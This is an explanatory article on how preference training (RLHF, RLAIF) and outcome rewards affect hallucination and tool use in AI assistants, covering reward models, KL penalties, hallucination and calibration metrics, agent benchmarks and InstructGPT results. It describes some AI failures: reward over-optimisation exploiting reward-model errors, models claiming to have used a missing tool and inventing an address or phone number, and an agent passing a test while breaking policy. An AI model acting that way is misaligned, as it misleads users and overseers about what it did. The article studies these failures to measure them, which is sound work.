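# How RLHF and RLAIF change hallucination rates and tool use in AI assistants

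## What RLHF, RLAIF and built-in tools are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to write answers that the second one scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that an AI model judges the answers. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, and developers have since used RLHF, RLAIF or both to train most leading assistants. Most of these assistants can also call built-in tools, which are ordinary software that the developer supplies with the assistant, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a file reader.

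Assistants also hallucinate, which means they present statements as fact when those statements are false or their sources do not support them. Training on judgements can change how an assistant answers when it lacks the facts, and a search tool can let it look facts up instead of relying on memory. How well either works depends on the details of the training.

### From raw text to preference pairs

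Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains the model on a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, trace hallucination partly to this objective, which favours what is statistically likely over what is true. The model is trained to predict popular misconceptions in the text as well as their corrections.

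A pretrained model contains a lot of information but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training the same base model further, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and dates of office. The base model already contained the fact, and the further training made it give that fact as an answer and then stop.

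That habit comes first from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining but computing it only on the answer's tokens. Around 2022, some ten thousand examples were enough; the Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, most of them written by other models. SFT shows the model one answer to copy but never an answer to avoid. Srivastava and Aggarwal say that supervised training can teach factual reliability, but only to the extent that the examples display it.

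Next, developers collect preference pairs, in which two answers are compared, because it is much easier to say which answer is better than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer.

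The preferred answer in that pair was also the more accurate one, but the pair doesn't show whether the person chose it for being right or for being longer and more courteous. People also disagree about which answers are better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

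### The reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer, including answers that no person has ever seen. A reward model supplies it. The usual way to build one is to take a language model, remove the layer that outputs the next token, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single score. Call the score of the preferred answer r_w and that of the rejected answer r_l. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a judge preferring the first answer depends only on the gap between the scores:

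P(first preferred) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the judge actually made:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model implies a 73% chance that a judge prefers the first answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge had chosen the other answer, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.31, and training would have pushed the scores closer together and eventually reversed their order.

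Scores of 102 and 101 would give exactly the same loss as 2 and 1. Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. This matters for factual accuracy because no particular score means that an answer is true. If both answers in a pair are false, the judge still picks one, and the reward model learns to score that one higher.

### Optimising against the reward

In the last stage the model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective to maximise is

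average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To estimate it, the training program samples answers from π and averages the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. If π_ref would give an answer 2% of the time and π gives it 20% of the time, that answer contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

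The KL term is included because the reward model only approximates human judgement. It learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores for very different text can be badly wrong. A strong optimiser exploits those errors. Lambert lists the outputs that result when control of this process fails: repeated text, rare tokens that happen to raise the score, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in an extremely wrong answer. This is called over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while quality as people would judge it peaks and then declines. Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable with any learned reward, and a stronger KL penalty as a way to reduce it, though this slows training.

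The objective also has an exact solution, which Lambert derives on the way to explaining DPO (below). The best possible new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(answer) × e^(reward / β)

So in theory the training reweights answers that the starting model could already produce. If two answers were equally likely at the start and have rewards of 2 and 1, the first becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. An answer that the starting model would almost never give stays rare unless its reward is very large, but a fluent false answer that it gave readily needs little extra reward to become more likely. The KL term therefore guards reasonably well against gibberish but poorly against plausible errors.

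Three algorithms come up throughout the literature:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of answers that score better than a learned estimate had predicted, and limits how far any one update can move the model.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the preference pairs themselves, widening the gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers relative to the starting model.
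- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### AI judges and outcome rewards

In RLAIF, an AI model supplies the labels instead of people, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. The best-known early version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A model receives a prompt, two candidate answers and one or more written principles (Lambert's examples include "Is the answer truthful?"), and picks the answer that better fits the principles. Developers then train a reward model on these choices, as in RLHF. In newer variants, an AI judge scores each answer directly against a checklist written for that prompt.

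The obvious attraction of AI labels is their cost, which Lambert puts at under a cent each in 2026, compared with a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, for a human preference label. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. For example, AI judges tend to rate their own answers above those of other models. This difference matters a lot for hallucination. Random errors average out as the dataset grows, but if an AI judge has learned the same falsehood as the model it is judging, it will approve that falsehood every time, and more data won't correct the error.

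An outcome reward comes from a program that checks whether the result is right, rather than from preferences. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the checker extracts the final number from the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents.

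Outcome rewards suit tool calls well because software can compare a call with the correct one. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains models to operate Atlassian's workplace software, using a checker that examines the values inside each call and the order of the calls. The checker runs in under a second without contacting the real service. Outcome rewards require a result that a program can check, so they do not suit a long explanation of opportunity cost or most of what people ask an assistant to write. They also give full reward to a correct final number when the reasoning that led to it contains an error.

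### Two kinds of hallucination

People use the word "hallucination" for two failures that call for different tests. The first, closed-domain hallucination, is content that does not appear in the text the model was supposed to rely on. If a user pastes in meeting minutes that give no date and the model's summary includes one, that date is a closed-domain hallucination even if it is correct. The second is a false statement from memory, which the model makes without a source text, such as naming a former president of South Africa as the current one.

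A faithful summary of a mistaken document contains no closed-domain hallucination but is still false. Ouyang and colleagues therefore measured invention and falsehood separately. They had people mark invented content in tasks such as summarisation, and used a question set called TruthfulQA to measure truth about the world. They warned that the two measures together capture only a small part of what truthfulness means. A careful reader can check a closed-domain claim using only the source text, but checking a claim made from memory requires knowledge of the subject, which the person or model comparing two answers may not have.

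### One tool call, from question to answer

A search tool turns the second kind of problem into the first. Take the question about South Africa's president again. Pretraining data stop at some date, so a model answering from memory may be out of date through no fault in its training. With a search tool, the sequence runs like this:

1. The assistant's software puts a description of each available tool into the model's prompt: its name, what it does and what arguments it takes.
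2. The user's question arrives. The model generates a structured request, for example `web_search(query="current president of South Africa")`. At this point the request is only text, and nothing has happened yet.
3. A separate program, the orchestrator, recognises the request and runs the search.
4. The orchestrator adds the results to the conversation, marked as tool output.
5. The model continues from there with the results in its context. It may request another search or open a page. Once it produces a reply that contains no further request, the loop ends and the user sees the reply.

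A reply is grounded if it matches the content of the retrieved pages, so that a reader can trace it to a source. Any step leading to a grounded reply can fail. The model may skip the search and answer from memory, send a poor query, or request a tool that does not exist. It may retrieve a good page and misreport it, which is a closed-domain hallucination with a web page as the source. It may also describe a search that it never ran. Many systems use ordinary software to force each request to match the declared format, which prevents malformed calls but not well-formed calls with the wrong query. Even a fully grounded answer can be false if the page itself is wrong.

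### The question of attribution

An assistant has usually been through all of these kinds of training, some of them several times. The Tülu 3 recipe, one of the few published in full, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then outcome rewards on about ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 ended its training with a stage that mixed outcome and preference rewards. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists and then teaching one final model to match them. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

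When a new release of an assistant hallucinates less or uses tools better, the improvement could have come from any of a dozen changes, including a better search engine. An experiment that changes one training step and holds the rest fixed can show how that step affects the assistant's reliability, which comparing releases cannot.

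## How hallucination and tool reliability are measured

To measure how a training step affects hallucination, researchers usually compare the model's "hallucination rate" before and after it. However, the term refers to several different quantities, and a training step can lower one while raising another.

### Short answers

On a short factual question a model can be right, be wrong or abstain. Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions.

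| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong | 20 | 18 |
| Abstained | 30 | 2 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 18% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 29% | 18% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 40% | 90% |

Model B does slightly better than Model A over all questions and clearly better over attempted questions. But of the 20 questions Model B didn't answer correctly, it gave a false answer to 18 instead of abstaining. On that measure it looks far worse than Model A.

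The last row is the definition that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use for a benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models get no tools, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Partly right answers count in the denominator only:

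hallucination rate = wrong / (partly right + wrong + abstained)

This rate estimates how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer. It is easy to misread as the chance that an answer is false, which is only 18% for Model B. It can also rise when a model improves. If further training taught Model A the answers to 20 of the questions on which it used to abstain, it would have 70 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 10 abstentions. It would give no more false answers than before, and its rate over attempted questions would fall from 29% to 22%, but its AA-Omniscience rate would rise from 40% to 67%.

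A model that abstains on everything never gives a false answer, so a hallucination rate means little without the share of right answers. Jackson and colleagues combine the two in an index, which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, divides the result by the number of questions, and multiplies by 100. Model A scores 30 and Model B scores 62. Model B would score higher whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, because it has more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the oddity that a model that abstained every time would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they first tested.

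Results also depend on the instructions, since a model may guess less when it is allowed to abstain. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tell the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain, and measure wrong answers as a share of all questions. They then ask the questions again, telling the model to make its best guess. If training has cut wrong answers in the first run without reducing right answers in the second, the model has kept its knowledge and become more willing to abstain. If right answers fall in both runs, it may have lost some knowledge.

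### Long answers

A biography contains dozens of statements, so a single verdict of right or wrong is too coarse. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and computes the share that Wikipedia supports. Scoring whole sentences would also be too coarse, because about 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts.

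FActScore leaves out the prompts on which a model abstains and gives no credit for coverage, so an answer with only two safe facts scores 100%. For long answers, Chen and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of claims that are incorrect, which they equate with one minus this kind of score. Their paper therefore uses "hallucination rate" for both a share of claims and a share of questions.

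Irrelevant facts lower FActScore as much as false ones do, so one minus the score isn't exactly a rate of false statements. In the biographies ChatGPT wrote for the original study, human annotators found that 58% of the facts were supported, 32% were unsupported, and about 10% were irrelevant to the request.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, designed a metric for answers that mix facts with advice, opinion or examples. It extracts only claims that someone could check, looks for support in Google results, and combines two numbers:

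precision P = supported claims / all extracted claims

recall R = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. If K is 20, an answer with 16 claims, 12 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67. An answer with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40. VeriScore therefore ranks the answer with four unsupported claims above the one with none. That ranking may be reasonable as a measure of usefulness, but a higher VeriScore does not imply fewer errors. A model trained on VeriScore can also raise its reward by writing more.

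VeriScore results from different papers may not be comparable. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, so a model's score depends partly on the other models in the study. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is a lower threshold.

The strictest option is to count answers that contain at least one error. If an answer makes 40 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being false, about 55% of answers will contain an error. The real share would be lower if errors cluster. Min and colleagues suspect that they do, because one false statement can lead the model to make others. Chen and colleagues use this all-or-nothing rule in a training reward, which is 1 if a grader finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

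### How AI graders check claims, and where they err

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so most studies now use an AI grader. The grader extracts the claims, a search finds evidence for each one, and the grader decides whether the evidence supports the claim, but errors can occur at each step.

A grader can fill its list of claims with trivia at the extraction step. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an earlier checker that splits up everything in a text, had extracted "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims about Longwood House, the first being that it is a place. Trivial truths lower the measured error rate, and a fact listed in four versions counts four times. VeriScore extracts claims one sentence at a time, using a few neighbouring sentences as context so that it can replace "he" or "it" with a name. Human raters preferred its lists to SAFE's in 93%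 of comparisons.

A more basic problem is that search results often don't settle whether a claim is true. When people checked 320 extracted claims against Google results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for under 3%. The results did not settle the other 42%. Song and colleagues also looked separately at claims that their automatic checker had marked as unsupported, including one that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. That may be true, but no single search result covered the whole claim. VeriScore puts contradicted and unsettled claims into a single "unsupported" category, so most of what it counts against a model is unverified rather than shown to be false. The reward that Chen and colleagues use errs in the opposite direction. It penalizes only contradicted claims, so a model can invent a detail without penalty if no retrieved page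 mentions it.

The measured rate of supported facts also depends on the grader. In the FActScore study, people found support for 42.5% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies. ChatGPT rated 82% of the same facts as supported when it graded from memory, and 48% when it was given Wikipedia passages. Even with the passages, most of its errors were unsupported facts that it marked as supported. A smaller grader, which combined Meta's LLaMA model with a statistical check, came closer to the human figure, at 41%. It was worse than ChatGPT at judging individual facts, but it made errors in both directions, and they largely cancelled out.

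Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, but that figure applies to the average score, not to individual verdicts. The error also varies with the model that wrote the text. The LLaMA grader's score was within half a point for ChatGPT's biographies but ten points too low for those of Perplexity, an assistant that searches the web. This is a problem for training experiments because training changes how a model writes. If a grader is more lenient towards the new style, some of the measured improvement will be grader error.

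Those graders are from 2023, and current ones are much stronger. *Only Say What You Know*, for example, runs VeriScore with GPT-5. A stronger grader should make fewer errors, but it cannot determine whether a claim is true when the search returns nothing relevant. Human labels also contain errors. When Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of Perplexity's facts that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found three labelling mistakes and one case in which Wikipedia was wrong.

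Short answers take fewer steps to grade, but someone still has to decide borderline cases. The answer to one AA-Omniscience question is 24.8 million Btu per ton of coal coke, and the grading rules count "25" as partly right and "28.0" as wrong. Yet they count "1.5" as wrong when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment and then suggests two philosophers, the rules count that as abstaining. These rulings are defensible, but another research group could easily rule differently and get a different rate from the same answers.

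### Calibration

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some estimate of whether its answer is correct. It can state its confidence in words or numbers, or researchers can compute a confidence from the probabilities it gave to its tokens. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that if a model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

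Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%. It gives another 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 16 right, which is 40%. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 percentage points in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is +0.10 here and indicates overconfidence. It also warns that ECE changes with the number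 of bins.

A low ECE does not make a model's confidence useful. The model in this example gets 64 of its 100 answers right, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 64%, its ECE would fall to zero, but its confidence would not help anyone pick out the doubtful answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about a model that always states its overall accuracy.

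The Brier score penalizes this trick. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The original model scores 0.20, and the one that always gives 64% scores 0.23. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to an agent's confidence that it has completed a task, and uses the Brier score for its overall rating of how predictable an agent's failures are.

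### From single tool calls to finished tasks

The simplest way to test tool use is to check one call at a time. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) converts each call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments and their values. Software then compares the tree with a reference, so differences in spacing or in the order of named arguments don't matter. The method works best when an argument has only one or a few right values, such as a date or an order number, and less well for a web search, where many different queries could work.

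BFCL has since grown into a collection of tests. According to documentation from EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, version 4 gives 40% of the overall score to agentic tasks such as web search and memory, and 30% to multi-turn conversations. Two kinds of single-call test get 10% each. The last 10% goes to a hallucination category, which tests whether the model refrains from calling a function when none is relevant, so a model can rise on the leaderboard while getting worse at this.

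Some of the longer conversations leave out a function or a piece of information that the agent needs. If a user asks to set up two-factor authentication but has given no phone number, the agent should ask for one. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that decided to ask at the end of its reasoning, but then called the tool with a made-up number. A checker that looked only at the format of the call would have passed it.

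High accuracy on single calls can still leave many tasks unfinished. If an agent gets each call right 95% of the time and a task needs ten calls, it will complete the task about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. *T1-Bench* (2026) reports both how many individual calls were right and how many whole conversations had every required call, argument and output correct.

Another approach is to check only the final result, not the steps that led to it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent on customer service for a shop or an airline. The agent reads the company's policy, calls tools that change a database, and talks to a customer played by GPT-4. At the end, a program compares the database with the only correct final state.

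In one of the shop's tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but would settle for whichever saves more money. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the correct return and its messages include the two amounts the customer asked about. It can conduct the conversation in any way. Yao and colleagues point out that the agent could therefore pass even if it broke the shop's policy by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

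### Repeated attempts

An agent that completes a task once may fail the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding on each of eight independent attempts has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It suits problems such as coding, where tests can identify the attempt that worked.

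To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in three runs out of four, both runs succeed in three of the six possible pairs, so pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

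Multiplying an agent's average success rate by itself underestimates how often it will succeed on every attempt at a task when some tasks are harder than others. Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks per attempt and had a pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so the model completed some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

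That difference matters to anyone deciding which tasks to hand over. Two agents can both average 50% but differ in how predictable they are. If the first always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^8 is 50%, and its user can learn which tasks to avoid. If the second has a 50% chance on every task, its pass^8 is 0.4%. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, which gives the first agent a 1 and the second a 0. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The choice of measure still makes a large difference for recent models. In *E-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in three tries on 83% of tasks, and in all three on 58%.

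### When no suitable tool exists

Most of these tests include a tool that can do the job. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimpleToolHalluBench, a benchmark built around 296 tools in which the right tool is deliberately missing. In the no-tool test, the user asks the model to use a tool by name, for instance to find a restaurant's address, but the model has no tools. In the distractor test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only one tool, which cannot help, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

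Human reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory, so the only correct response is to say that the tool is missing, or at most to explain how one would use it. In one example from the no-tool test, the model claimed to have used the address tool and gave the restaurant's address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

An AI judge, DeepSeek's R1, reads each response and marks it as a hallucination if the model claims that the tool exists, calls it, invents a substitute or simply answers the question. The hallucination rate for each test is the share of its responses marked as hallucinations. Yin and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and report that the vast majority agreed with their own, but they give no figure.

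In the no-tool test, the system prompt describes the model only as a helpful assistant, so the model has to infer that it has no tools because none are mentioned. The prompt in the distractor test includes long instructions for calling functions, which may encourage the model to call one. Both tests cover a single step, so they don't measure how an invented result affects the rest of a longer task. Since declining is always correct in these tests, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so Yin and colleagues also test their models on tasks where the right tools are present.

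### What a study design can show

In a before-and-after test, researchers run the same prompts and grader on a model before and after one training step. If the hallucination rate falls from 30% to 20%, and the test is large enough to rule out chance, the step caused the fall. But a single step includes the training data, the reward and the format of the answers, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

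To isolate the effect of one ingredient, researchers train the same starting model more than once and vary only that ingredient. Yin and colleagues trained one model twice with the same data, reward and settings, but required only one version to write out its reasoning before calling a tool. A difference between the two versions suggests that the reasoning requirement had an effect, although some of the difference could be chance because each version was trained only once. Lu and colleagues kept the reward fixed and changed the data, then kept the data fixed and changed the training objective. Chen and colleagues compared several rewards on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so their results describe what each reward achieved within that limit.

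These experiments mostly use small open models, because training a model several times is expensive. The results may not hold for an assistant that is hundreds of times larger or goes through several more stages of training.

The "before" and "after" figures also have to come from the same experiment. On the no-tool test, Yin and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 4% to 5% for Qwen3-8B, while Lu and colleagues report 60% for the same model. The system prompt, the judge and the sampling settings could each affect the result, and the gap is larger than most training effects. Taking one figure from each paper would therefore show a large change even though nobody had retrained the model.

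Comparing two released products can tell a customer which one currently gives fewer false answers to the test prompts, but too much else differs between releases to credit the training on feedback. A product may also combine several models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each request. OpenAI continuously retrains the router on signals that include which responses users prefer. A lower hallucination rate could therefore mean that the models had improved, or that the router was sending more of the hard questions to the slower one.

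## What human-preference training did to hallucination in before-and-after tests

The best-known early test of whether RLHF reduces hallucination came from OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. It showed a large reduction, but the baseline model had not been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) either. Compared with a model that had only SFT, the effect of RLHF depends on which kind of hallucination is measured.

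### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues started from three sizes of GPT-3, a pretrained model, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for SFT. They also ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. The PPO stage used 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers.

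PPO made the models worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. To limit the damage, Ouyang and colleagues mixed next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining data into the PPO stage. "InstructGPT" refers to the models trained with this mix.

On closed-domain tasks, contractors found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

GPT-3 was easy to beat because it often didn't attempt the task. In one example, the prompt contained a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list. GPT-3 continued the recipe, adding its own baking time and temperature. InstructGPT added similar baking instructions and then wrote a list that included eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef, although the recipe gave no amount for either. The contractor who answered the same prompt just listed the ingredients.

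### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

The paper's chart of these ratings also includes the SFT models, which hallucinated less than the RLHF models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the web page that announced InstructGPT in January 2022, gives figures for all three stages:

| | GPT-3 | After SFT | After SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucination (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
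| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The 17.2% for InstructGPT differs from the paper's 21%, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. With either figure, SFT removed about four fifths of the closed-domain hallucination, and RLHF then more than doubled what was left. The paper's drop from 41% to 21% combines the effects of both steps.

One objection to this reading is that the figures pool the three model sizes. In an online discussion of the chart, a reader argued that the SFT model hallucinated less only at 175 billion parameters, and only slightly. Ouyang and colleagues confirm in the paper that they pooled the sizes, and say they did so because of the amount of data. Summarisation, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up under 9% of the prompts in their ranking data.

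The paper's appendix shows the ratings by size only as a graph, but the pooled figures cast doubt on the "small margin". If each kind of model's ratings were split equally among the three sizes, and SFT had no advantage at the two smaller sizes, SFT would need a lead of at least 28 percentage points at the largest size to produce the pooled gap of 9.4 points. A small lead at one size could produce that gap only if the mix of sizes differed a lot between the SFT and RLHF ratings. Even if the reader were right about the smaller models, the result for the largest would be more relevant, because it is the closest of the three to a modern assistant.

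Ouyang and colleagues did not test why RLHF had this effect. One possible reason is that they told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when producing the training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Contractors may therefore have preferred answers with more detail, such as a shopping list with quantities, because they looked more helpful.

### TruthfulQA at each stage

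TruthfulQA gives the opposite result, with no gain from SFT and a doubling of the score from RLHF. It has 817 short questions that tempt a model to repeat a popular falsehood, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model can avoid falsehood by declining to answer, so graders also record whether an answer is informative. The appendix of the InstructGPT paper has scores from automatic graders for each stage and size. These are the results for the smallest and largest models when the prompt contained a few sample questions and answers:

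| | 1.3B: true | 1.3B: true and informative | 175B: true | 175B: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31% | 19% | 28% | 25% |
| SFT | 32% | 27% | 52% | 27% |
| RLHF without pretraining data | 55% | 52% | 76% | 75% |
| InstructGPT | 30% | 29% | 71% | 69% |

At 175 billion parameters, SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers but barely changed the share that were both true and informative. The SFT model had mostly learned to avoid false statements by giving uninformative answers. After RLHF, nearly all true answers were also informative.

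Ouyang and colleagues report one exception to the improvement, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The table shows the same pattern for truth alone, with InstructGPT at 30% and GPT-3 at 31%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model that had RLHF without the pretraining data OpenAI mixed in scored 55%, so the exception seems to come from that data rather than from learning on preferences.

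The appendix also reports results for a prompt that told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. Among the 175-billion-parameter models, this prompt reduced untrue answers from 48% to 15% for the SFT model, and from 25% to 6% for the model that had RLHF without pretraining data. The second model's share of true and informative answers also fell, from 75% to 59%. For InstructGPT, untrue answers rose from 29% to 39%. Preference training was therefore not necessary for a model to abstain when told to, and it did not guarantee that the model would.

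### The argument that imitation teaches models to make things up

The Decoder reports that OpenAI co-founder and InstructGPT researcher John Schulman described two types of hallucination in a 2023 talk on reinforcement learning and truthfulness. One was "pattern completion behavior", where the model fails to express its own uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) sets out Schulman's argument that supervised fine-tuning encourages this behaviour and reinforcement learning can correct it.

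The argument applies to questions that a model must answer from memory. Suppose a trainer writes a correct answer to such a question and trains the model to imitate it. If the model has already stored the fact, it learns to answer questions from stored facts. If it hasn't, it may memorise this one answer, which does little harm. But it may also learn to produce plausible answers in general, whether or not it has the information. The trainer can't leave out the harmful examples, because nobody has a list of the facts the model has stored.

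With reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. A few guesses may be right, but most made-up answers are wrong and score badly, so over time the model should do better by relying on its stored knowledge and abstaining otherwise. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for an error. With rewards of 1, 0 and −3, for example, a model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − 3(1 − p) for answering, which is better than abstaining only if p is above 75%.

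Goldberg adds that if a model never says "I don't know", the trainer has no abstentions to reward, so the model may first need some supervised fine-tuning on examples of abstaining. It may then abstain too often.

The argument also implies a problem with training one model on another's answers, which was a popular way to build open assistants in 2023. The student model hasn't learned the same facts as the teacher, so it is trained to assert things that only the teacher had learned and to abstain on questions it could have answered.

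In the InstructGPT chart, the SFT models hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and the RLHF models, which is a good reason to reject the broad claim that SFT causes hallucination and RLHF cures it. A reader of Goldberg's post objected that the chart also contradicts Goldberg's argument, but it doesn't test that narrower claim. The chart covers closed-domain tasks, where the facts are in the prompt. Goldberg explicitly limits the argument to questions answered from memory, and thinks SFT works well when the text is supplied.

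TruthfulQA comes closer to testing the argument that SFT teaches models to make things up by imitation, because models answer it from memory. RLHF improved on SFT, as the argument predicts. But the argument also predicts that SFT would make the 175-billion-parameter model less truthful than GPT-3, and it didn't. TruthfulQA also mostly tests whether a model repeats myths that were common in its training data, rather than whether it invents an answer when it has no information.

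Another reader questioned the mechanism, arguing that if SFT updates all of a model's weights, it could teach new facts just as pretraining does, and the model would then know the answers it gives. Someone replied that a model trained on the populations of some countries still wouldn't know the populations of the others, but would have learned to answer such questions with a number.

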